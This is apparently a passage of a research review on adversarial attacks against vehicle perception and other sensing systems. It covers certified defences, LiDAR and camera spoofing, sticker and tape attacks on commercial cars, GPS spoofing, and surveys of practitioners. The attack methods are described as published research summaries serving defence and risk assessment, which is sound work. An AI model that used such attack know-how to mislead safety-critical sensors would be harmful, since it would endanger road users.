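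No one can run the classifier on infinitely many copies, so p₁ has to be a cautious estimate from a sample. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, one can be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it does so for 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9. For a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, even the smaller radius would require 30,000 classifier runs a second. But the method needs only the classifier's answers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this is why it works for ImageNet networks that earlier proofs could not cover.

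Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures as correctly classified under any perturbation with a length below 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input of 150,528 numbers, a perturbation of that length changes each number by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

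RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a different kind of proof for the per-pixel budget of 8. The proof covers 32.24% of test images, and the network still classified 32.64% correctly under the best attack, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of normal images correctly.

### Large changes in one place

Robustness to small changes in every reading can conflict with robustness to a large change in one. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak readings and one extra reading that is right 95% of the time, an ordinary classifier might average the weak readings, while adversarial training would favour the reliable one. An attacker able to change any single reading by 10 could then defeat the adversarially trained classifier by changing the reliable reading, but could barely shift the ordinary classifier's average.

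| Classifier | No attack | Every reading shifted by 0.06 | One reading changed by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak readings | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.81% |
| The reliable reading alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Changing one weak reading by 10 moves the average by only 0.001, a tenth of its standard deviation, but the same change to the reliable reading always reverses that reading. The second attacker resembles someone with a sticker, and the classifier that resists the first attacker fails against the second.

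Real networks are less extreme, but Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found the problem in practice. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2020) reports that both adversarial training with projected gradient descent and randomised smoothing gave very limited protection against attacks such as stickers on stop signs and patterned spectacle frames. Adversarial training worked much better when the training images contained small adversarial rectangles instead, so the method can be useful if the developer trains against the right set of changes.

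Choosing that set is difficult even among similar attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric shapes. This made the networks more robust to new shapes but not to new colour schemes. Six people who classified pictures with such overlays were more than 93% accurate at every overlay strength.

Attacks through LiDAR or a camera's exposures fit a per-pixel budget even less well. The frustum attack changed a car's apparent position by adding false points without shifting the real ones, so training a model to withstand small shifts in each point would not defend against it. Pulsed light made half of an iPhone's frames at least 80% darker. That much darkening takes a pixel value from 100 to 20 or lower, a change at least ten times the usual limit. If every value in an ImageNet-sized picture dropped by 80, the perturbation would have a length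 of about 120, compared with the 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified.

### Certificates against patches

For a patch attack, it is sensible to limit the patch's area but let the attacker change anything inside it. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi used this limit in a proof of robustness in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). Their classifier processes one narrow band of the image at a time, and the result for each band counts as a vote.

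A picture 32 pixels wide can be divided into 32 overlapping bands, each 4 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. Each band gives one vote, and a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. If all 8 votes switched from the winner to the runner-up, the lead would shrink by 16. A result of 25 votes to 7, a lead of 18, is therefore safe wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever is printed on it. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5 patches, with about 84% accuracy on unaltered images.

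*PatchCleanser* (Chong Xiang and colleagues, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one of them must hide the whole patch. It classifies the image with every pair of masks in place. If the classifier gives the correct answer for every pair on the clean image, no patch of the assumed size can change the result. On ImageNet, the method certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. This is a much better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than certified defences achieve against small changes across the whole image, because a patch leaves most of the image unchanged.

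These certificates depend on the assumed patch size. A sticker on a sign fills more of the frame as the car approaches. The patterns that fooled stereo cameras can cover much of the back of a vehicle, and pulsed light reaches every band at once. The results above also come from naming the main object in a picture, which is easier to certify than finding every pedestrian in a street.

### Checks that use physics

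Another family of defences checks whether the readings could describe a real scene, regardless of how the attack works. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton and colleagues list four very simple checks for LiDAR: a scan can contain only a limited number of points, most pulses should return, data packets should arrive at regular intervals, and when a sensor reports two echoes from one pulse, the second must come from farther away. These checks stop careless attackers, but the attacks in that study were designed to pass all four.

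Jiachen Sun and colleagues (2020) based a defence on the fact that solid objects block light. A fake car made of a few LiDAR points does not hide the background as a real car would. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that checking for this cut the average success rate of a spoofing attack from around 80% to 5.5%. A year later, Hallyburton and colleagues presented the frustum attack, which uses the outline of a real car, and reported that it evaded existing defences against LiDAR spoofing.

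Checking an object's distance against its known size gives some protection against the frustum attack. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall at 15 metres appears 70 pixels tall. If the LiDAR data place it at 22 metres, it would have to be 2.2 metres tall, which is suspicious for an ordinary car. But cars and vans range from perhaps 1.4 to 2 metres tall, so a height of 70 pixels fits any distance from 14 to 20 metres, and an attacker who stays within that range passes the check.

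Checks on **motion over time** set a similar limit. A check might reject any vehicle that seems to accelerate faster than 5 metres per second squared. A false track can still drift ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 metres from the true position in the first second and 10 metres in two. The attacker has to move the track gradually, which is a serious constraint if the laser can only stay on target for half a second. Replaying recent data in reverse is harder to catch this way, because the objects still move smoothly.

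Requiring agreement across sensors gave the best protection against false objects in the comparison of fusion designs. The designs that rejected disagreement also lost real objects, so the vehicle needs a safe response to disagreement, not just a rule for discarding one sensor's data. Hallyburton and colleagues found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion software relied heavily on LiDAR for positions. The same reliance makes the vehicle vulnerable when the LiDAR is compromised.

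### Layers of imperfect defences

Many engineers would reply that a car doesn't need a proof of robustness, because an attack that has to get past a hardened model, a patch detector, a physical check and a second sensor may be too difficult to be worth attempting. If each of four layers stops 80% of attacks and the layers fail independently, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of attacks get through all of them.

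That calculation works for random faults, but an attacker looks for inputs that defeat all the layers at once. If one attack in five can pass every layer, the success rate stays at 20% no matter how many layers there are. Warren He and colleagues tested combined defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are Not Strong* (2017), including some designed to work together. An attacker who knew about the whole combination still found adversarial examples that changed the input only slightly.

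*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a layered detector for cameras. One network learns to recognise five types of attack, a second stage checks whether the classifier's answer changes when the picture is flipped, blurred or compressed, and a third turns those measurements into a verdict with an estimate of its uncertainty. On a collection of small photographs, the detector was right 90.7% of the time. All the stages work from the same picture, which makes them more likely to fail together, and Boughdiri and colleagues name adaptive and physical attacks as remaining risks. If its errors were spread evenly, a camera running at 30 frames a second would also raise nearly three false alarms every second in ordinary use.

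Layered defences have a better record when the layers depend on different physical facts. In the complete driving system that Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested, known attacks on stop signs caused no traffic violations. Pulse fingerprinting forced attackers to learn a LiDAR sensor's scan timing, though it did not make the sensor immune. To hide a car from three kinds of sensor, attackers needed objects carried by drones. In each case, even without a certificate, the attacker needed more knowledge, more equipment or a better position.

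The main objection also comes from Wang and colleagues, whose own attack, designed for the whole system, did cause violations. When an attack is called impractical, often nobody has yet tried that hard to make it work. Whether it is practical also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. At a success rate of 0.16%, a thousand independent attempts have an 80% chance of at least one success. Making a thousand attempts with a laser beside a road would be slow and conspicuous, so layers offer real protection against that attack. But if thousands of cars drive past a printed pattern, each car is another attempt that requires no further work from the attacker. If those cars run the same software, a pattern that works on the first may well work on the rest.

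## Observations of products and incidents in the field

Manufacturers keep their machine-learning models secret, so outsiders have to buy, borrow or rent a car and watch what it does. Few researchers have had enough cars to test whether a pattern that fools one also fools others. Most of the evidence on whether anybody outside research attacks such systems comes from war, shipping and fraud.

### Lane markings, wipers and a speed sign

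Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a car whose driver-assistance computer the researchers had already broken into. They could feed it pictures and read its outputs, but they had to treat its neural networks as black boxes. One network used camera pictures to detect whether the windscreen was wet. Using only the network's outputs to guide their search, the researchers found changes to one picture that people could hardly see but that raised its rain score from 0.01 to 0.82. They could not reproduce such fine changes outdoors, so they ran a new search with the car's camera pointed at a television and found a picture that started the wipers on a dry windscreen. Tesla replied that drivers would not face a situation in which a television stood directly in front of the windscreen.

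Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla. Patches around the line removed it from the dashboard display, but even the smallest change that worked was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The researchers concluded that the lane detector was robust, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines. Such training might also make a detector accept too little as a line. When the researchers put a few small stickers on the road at a junction, the car detected a lane that did not exist and steered into the oncoming lane. Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time.

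In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee describe testing two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Stickers designed to fool the researchers' own image classifier also made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers until a single short strip of black tape on the 3 was enough. The cruise control could take its speed from the sign, and the car began to accelerate before the tester braked. This worked only the first time the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera was not fooled, though McAfee tested it only briefly.

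The stickers that fooled a learned classifier also fooled the car, which suggests that the car's camera also used a learned model. The tape is weaker evidence of that, because a 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8 to almost any program that reads digits, and perhaps to a hurried driver. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes an industry reply that autonomous vehicles will also use crowd-sourced maps. A map could help a car detect that it has misread a permanent sign, but would help less with a temporary one at roadworks.

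Other researchers have fooled commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently misled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), a drone projected a traffic sign and a commercial driver-assistance camera identified it as real. Each test covered one product or a closely related pair, so the results show that such attacks can work, but not how often they do.

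### Published attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how often published attacks work on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Ningfei Wang had also led the study in which known stop-sign attacks caused no violations by a complete driving system. The team rebuilt three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed each on two publicly available models because the cars' own models were secret.

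One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers tested these five recognition functions against six stickered versions of each sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times. The attacks failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

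The 6.67% is an average over attacks, but an attacker needs only the best one. Someone who tried all six altered stop signs would have found one that always worked on one of the two cars that recognise stop signs, but would have had no success with speed limit signs. Every combination of sign and car either always worked or never did, so success seems to depend on the particular combination and very little on luck.

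Five functions are also a small sample. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. To reach that figure, they count all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assume that each brand uses the same system in every model.

### Cars that remember signs

The cars' memory of signs may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an unseen object in memory for three seconds at most, but these cars remembered the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

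Suppose a car approaches a sign through m stretches of road, each just long enough for the system to memorise what it detects, and an attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To create a false one, it has to succeed only once. If the stretches are independent, the chances are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

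If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign through all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign register at least once 97% of the time. Laboratory studies usually average over frames, which would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to stop-sign attacks on models the attacker knew completely. The first column lists the abbreviations they used for the three attacks.

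| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden, average from 0 to 30 m | Same, in the worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector still found it nine times out of ten. The estimates are for cars travelling at 25 to 35 mph. At those speeds, a car can cross a stretch where the attack works poorly before the system memorises the sign, so FTE's estimate can be higher than its result in its worst stretch.

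Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Some of the attacks most likely failed because the cars' secret models differ too much from the public ones.

The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at that speed, but only 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, the sign stays hidden in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. The true difference is probably smaller, because successive seconds are not independent.

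Laboratory success rates therefore overstate how often an attack will hide a sign from a system with memory and understate how often it will make a false one appear. For the SIB method, used against models the attacker did not know, Wang and colleagues estimate success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. They tested only hiding on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not apply to false signs. The false lane, the sign misread as 85 and the projected sign all made a commercial system report something untrue, and according to the formula, memory makes this kind of attack more likely to succeed. The outcome of a misread sign is harder to predict because it also depends on whether a later, correct reading replaces the one in memory.

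### False positions at sea and in the air

Outside research, the best-documented manipulation of sensors involves satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so shifting one arrival time by a microsecond changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Jamming drowns the signals in noise and can leave the receiver with no position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver shows a wrong position that may look normal. The receiver calculates its position using geometry, not a learned model, so, as with the shaken gyroscope, better training would not remove the error.

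GPS interference with civilian flights is common. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The second figure is about 24 times the monthly average of the first, which is about 1,700 events. The gap is at least partly due to who was counting and how, since the two groups counted different things, possibly in different periods.

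RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes Georgia Tech research that identified 22 places where spoofing is concentrated. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, presents the study alongside the grounding of the ship MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025, but establishing that spoofing caused the grounding would require the ship's navigation records. RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) reports growing concern among marine insurers.

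Field evidence usually establishes a disruption more firmly than its cause, as two incidents from 2026 show. On 9 November, interference caused documented disruption to aviation in the Netherlands, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) infers that the source was a ship, probably Russian. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January night when seven ships approaching Long Beach made radio calls during GPS interference. Faulty or misused equipment can also cause interference, so the event alone is not evidence of an attack. Goward also writes for RNTF, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

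### Tyres on bombers

Satellite photographs from August 2023 show tyres spread over the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and confuse cruise missiles that find targets by matching images, but said that nobody knew whether this worked.

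Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, later gave a similar example at a public discussion of AI. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* quotes Moore's remark that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone reported this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Business Insider noted that Moore did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft, and SlashGear notes that Russia has never explained the tyres.

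The tyres are documented, and a US official has linked the technique to computer vision in general. Russia's purpose is a plausible inference. There is no public evidence that the tyres saved an aircraft, or that any missile aimed at one used a learned model. An image-matching seeker can use a fixed formula to compare the view below with a stored picture, much as two of the stereo-camera methods compare patches without a learned model. If the tyres did defeat a learned model, whoever placed them probably relied on common sense and scrap tyres.

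### Why there are so few confirmed attacks

Attackers may have easier methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and a small set of the others relied on tricks known for decades.

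A contest to evade phishing detectors suggests why attackers work this way. Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries to the model. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. To a criminal, an extra 288 queries may well matter less than the extra working time.

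*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examined eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that most were academic exercises, or had easier alternatives or simple remedies. In one that was certainly real, criminals in China stole photographs of people's faces, animated them with deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. This was a profitable attack on learned perception, but it worked by showing the model a convincing picture of the right person, without causing it to misread the face.

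In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined a deployed product with full access to its workings. They judged simple attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search.

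The other possibility is that such attacks happen but nobody recognises or reports them. Evtimov and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a model was under attack or processing unfamiliar input. McAfee's strip of tape looked so ordinary that many people who saw it did not realise anyone had altered the sign. After a crash, an investigator might blame a missed sign on the driver, the weather or a software fault. Armed forces have good reason to keep quiet about their successes and losses.

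The phishing data do not rule out undetected attacks. The samples came from cases in which the detector was uncertain, so the most successful adversarial pages, which would make it confidently wrong, would never have been queued for inspection. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research, but that is informative only if Tesla's records would have revealed a sticker on the road. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

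The availability of cheaper methods is the better explanation for why ordinary criminals seldom manipulate sensor data. Phishing and fraud pay, and researchers who studied what criminals do mostly found old tricks. Few people profit from making a stranger's car misread a sign, and a vandal can steal the sign instead. The argument is much weaker for states, which have the money and the motive to study an enemy's sensors. Raff and colleagues name governments, banks and companies that supply models to others as the organisations that should worry most. DARPA, the US military's research agency, regards the operational risk as unmeasured.

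The missing number matters for defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. If a fraction p of all inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

$$z < pA.$$

If A is 95% and z is 7.6 points, the average loss that Bunzel measured on CIFAR-10, attacks would have to make up at least 8% of all inputs. If they made up one in a million, an error caused by an attack would have to do about 87,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is conceivable if an ordinary error only makes a display flicker and an attack causes a collision. However, the calculation treats p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, and p could rise quickly once someone published a working attack.

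### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of a model's predictions, including confident ones, to put an upper bound on p, the fraction of inputs that are attacks. If an audit of 10,000 inputs finds no attacks, p is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is reassuring for a spam filter, but less so for a car. Two hours of driving at 30 frames a second produce 216,000 frames, and 0.03% of those is about two seconds of video, which could be long enough to cause a crash.

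Manufacturers would learn more by saving the raw sensor data from the seconds around every sudden stop, driver intervention or disagreement between sensors. A list of detected objects contains the model's mistake but not the input that caused it. With the raw data, an investigator could replay the scene, cover the suspicious object or replace it with a plain one of the same size, and see whether the error disappears. Recording the software version would also help, since an updated model may no longer make the mistake.

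The location of failures is another clue. If several cars with the same software fail at one spot that cars passed safely the week before, somebody should photograph any road sign there. The photographs might show mud, a faded digit or a new advertisement, any of which could cause the same cluster of failures, or a pattern that misleads one manufacturer's model but not people. If attackers prefer cheaper methods, such visits would mostly find missing signs, graffiti and ordinary faults. If attacks are going undetected, some of the unexplained failures would involve designed patterns.

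Failed attempts would also be useful evidence. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed the first time, even with full knowledge of the system, and that physical attacks on video tend to work in some frames and fail in others. A real campaign should therefore leave near misses in the data before it causes an accident. Only the manufacturers could count these, because cars do not broadcast what their cameras see. Ships and airliners do broadcast their positions, which lets outsiders spot and count impossible tracks.

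## Surveys of practitioners and reviews of the research

A manufacturer that saves the data from every failure still needs someone who can recognise an attack and, preferably, find weaknesses before the product goes on sale. Since 2020, researchers have questioned several hundred people who build machine-learning systems about this. The answers suggest that few test for attacks, but most of those questioned work with data such as sales figures and contracts, not with cameras or radar.

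### What practitioners do about testing

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about how they protected their models and which attacks worried them. They state in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but in the results they report 22 out of 25. Three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer, and the higher figure seems to include them. Even if all three had the right tools, 22 of the 28 organisations (79%) lacked them.

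Kumar and colleagues name several existing software libraries that let developers attack their own models, but only 5 of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of the subject. Many security analysts assumed that standard machine-learning software was already hardened against attack. The shortage was therefore partly one of knowledge, which training might fix as well as new software would.

When Kumar and colleagues asked which single attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples and none chose physical adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) The researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no products like cars or drones.

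Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, investigated why defences were lacking. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on a freelancing site without mentioning security, to avoid attracting mainly people who cared about it. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine-learning models. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, none monitored their models for attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

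The interviewees' courses and employers had rarely required them to learn about such attacks, and they found the research papers hard to apply. Nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for protecting the models, and the machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other. One engineer who had worked on radar for a defence contractor considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields. But a data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency told Mink and colleagues that attacks were a real concern because "we see it all the time". That is one person's account of classified work, but it fits the argument that states have more reason than ordinary criminals to manipulate an opponent's models.

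The number of defences reported also depends on what people call a defence. A protection specific to attacks on models came up in eight of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). The developers had often built it into their ordinary data processing and did not think of it as security. A survey with questions only about "security" could miss such protections.

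### What practitioners know about attacks

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a 32-question online survey of 139 practitioners. Twenty-four (17%) said that somebody had bypassed one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five described evasion. One reported job applicants who adapted their applications to the software. The other two reported image-recognition errors that had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

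The questionnaire also included a made-up attack that makes no sense, to check whether respondents would call any attack dangerous. Some rated it as highly relevant, but the real attacks scored significantly higher on average. The most common reason for dismissing evasion, given in 11 replies, was that an attacker could not reach the data going into the model. That may be true of a model that reads a company's internal records, but anybody can put something in front of a camera on a public road.

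*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and change. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion. Another 34.6% kept the model private but let outsiders submit inputs, which is enough for a black-box attack. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice.

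That conclusion is less certain for products with sensors, because the survey recorded only the access that companies knew they were giving. Someone who buys a car can show its camera any number of signs without the manufacturer's permission. White-box research also helps developers, who have full access to their models and can test them with the strongest attacks.

Few respondents in these surveys worked with physical sensors. About five of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had used images, sound or radar. In Grosse and colleagues' first survey, 5.7% worked for computer-vision organisations, and in the second, 9.2% worked for the car industry or its suppliers. That 9.2% is about 25 people, so a percentage based on their answers alone could be off by up to 20 points either way. More than half of the second sample used models that take at most 1,000 numbers as input, fewer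 than a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph contains. Carmakers may test much more thoroughly than the average respondent, or they may test no better. The earlier finding that sensor manufacturers mostly ignore unintended responses is more direct evidence about this industry, but it concerns the hardware, not the models.

It is also hard to tell how much has changed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who answered a question about the most likely kind of attack on a neural network, five chose poisoned training data and two chose altered inputs. People with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about such attacks. A background in machine learning made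 no detectable difference, but a survey of 12 people could easily miss a real one.

The surveys do not show a clear trend over time either. In 2020, 18% of organisations had working knowledge of attacks on models. In the 2022 survey, 29% of individuals reported some knowledge, and in 2023 just over half of Mink and colleagues' interviewees at least knew that such attacks existed. Awareness may have grown, but each survey also counted a lower level of knowledge than the last.

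All these studies record what people know, do and think they need, but they don't measure the risk those people face. A developer who has never heard of adversarial examples will not ask for a tool to find them, and one who has just heard about them from an interviewer may exaggerate the need. In Grosse and colleagues' first survey, people who knew more about attacks on models were more worried about them. To find out whether better tools would help, researchers would have to give them to some development teams and count the serious failures that those teams found and others missed.

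### What reviewers find missing

Literature reviews avoid the shortage of survey respondents who work with sensors, because reviewers can choose papers about sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan searched for research on attacks against the perception systems of road vehicles. They found 124 candidate papers and kept 48, all published between 2019 and 2025. Seventeen of these study attacks on cameras, seventeen on LiDAR and seven on radar. Only seven study fused sensors, and three of those manipulate just one sensor.

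Only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world tests, and fewer cover a range of weather and lighting. Khan and colleagues also found no study of an attack that gradually degrades a vehicle's perception, for example by corrupting a LiDAR's calibration. Some of the other gaps they list may not matter. For example, they found hardly any work on radar attacks that disrupt lane detection, but radar does not normally detect painted lines.

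Khan and colleagues report that about 75% of the papers offer either no defence or a narrow one against a specific attack, and that 16 of the 48 introduce defences designed for several sensors. These shares add up to 108%, so the figures should be treated with care. The 16 seem to be the papers that recommend sensor fusion as a defence, since the summary table marks about that many. Khan and colleagues object that such papers give no evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. If the 16 are those papers, there are fewer than 16 tested defences that compare one sensor with another.

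However, the review probably undercounts defences in general. Its listed search terms include "LiDAR spoofing" and "adversarial attacks" but nothing specific to defences. Its 48 papers do not include the 2020 defence by Jiachen Sun and colleagues against fake cars in LiDAR data.

Khan and colleagues attribute the lack of realistic tests partly to equipment. Driving simulators such as CARLA have no built-in support for physically realistic attacks. To reproduce a false LiDAR return, a simulator has to model the timing of the pulses, the spread of the beam and the processing inside the sensor. Khan and Hasan's own simulated attack on a camera and LiDAR, for example, left out the physics of both devices. Tests on real vehicles need a closed track, a safety driver and an expensively equipped car, which most university laboratories cannot provide. An attack on several sensors also requires knowledge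 of signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and few research groups have all three.

Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, reviewed more than 500 papers relevant to robots, vehicles and other AI systems that interact with the physical world. They describe the fragility of sensor fusion as an overlooked problem. Their summary of visual perception covers 29 attacks, 20 of them white-box. They classify 14 of the 29 as physical, but list only a simulator as the data source for four of those. Feng and colleagues call for closed-loop benchmarks that cover several sensors and trace errors from one part of a system to the next. They also write that industry treats security as an afterthought, but they offer this as background and did not survey companies. The three reviews draw on much the same literature, so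 their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Attacks that nobody publishes

Successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones. Reviews can cover only published attacks, so the attacks they cover probably succeed more often than attacks overall. This publication bias could be large. Suppose researchers try 100 attacks and 20 work. If they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the published attacks will include 18 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 69% instead of 20%.

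The size of the bias is uncertain. Along with the cars' memory for signs and their undisclosed models, it may help explain why published attacks did so much worse when Wang, Xie and colleagues tried them on four commercial cars. That study also shows that researchers can publish failures, at least when the failures contradict well-known successes.

Publication bias affects estimates of how often attacks work much more than evidence that they can work at all. One careful demonstration is enough to show that a system can fail, however many unsuccessful attempts went unreported. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a manufacturer that finds a working attack on its own car has little reason to publish it.

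The same problem affects the gaps that reviewers report. Khan and colleagues interpret the small number of papers on fused sensors as neglect, which is plausible because the experiments are expensive. But some researchers may have tried to fool several sensors at once and failed, without publishing the result. In that case, fusion would be a better defence than the published attacks suggest. A register of planned attacks would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

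### Needs that both groups name

The interviews and reviews have different weaknesses, but several of the same missing capabilities appear in both. The middle column of the table comes from Kumar et al. and Mink et al., and the last column comes from Khan et al. and Feng et al.

| Capability | Practitioners | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests before release | Tests that run automatically when developers change the software | Simulators that reproduce attacks on sensors realistically |
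| Tests of complete systems | Red teams that try to break the product by any means | Closed-loop benchmarks and attacks on fused sensors |
| Monitoring in use | Logs and alerts that security staff can understand | Detection of gradual damage to perception |
| Combined expertise | Machine-learning and security teams that work together | Research groups that also understand sensors and vehicles |

The match is only approximate. Kumar and colleagues drew up their list of 12 gaps by comparing machine learning with the established process for securing ordinary software, not by counting what interviewees asked for. The two groups also want different things under the same heading. An automated test that changes pixels would fit easily into a developer's routine but could not reproduce a laser aimed at a LiDAR. A detailed physical simulator could, but it might be too slow to run after every software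 change. Practitioners hardly mention the physics of sensors, probably because so few of them work with sensors.

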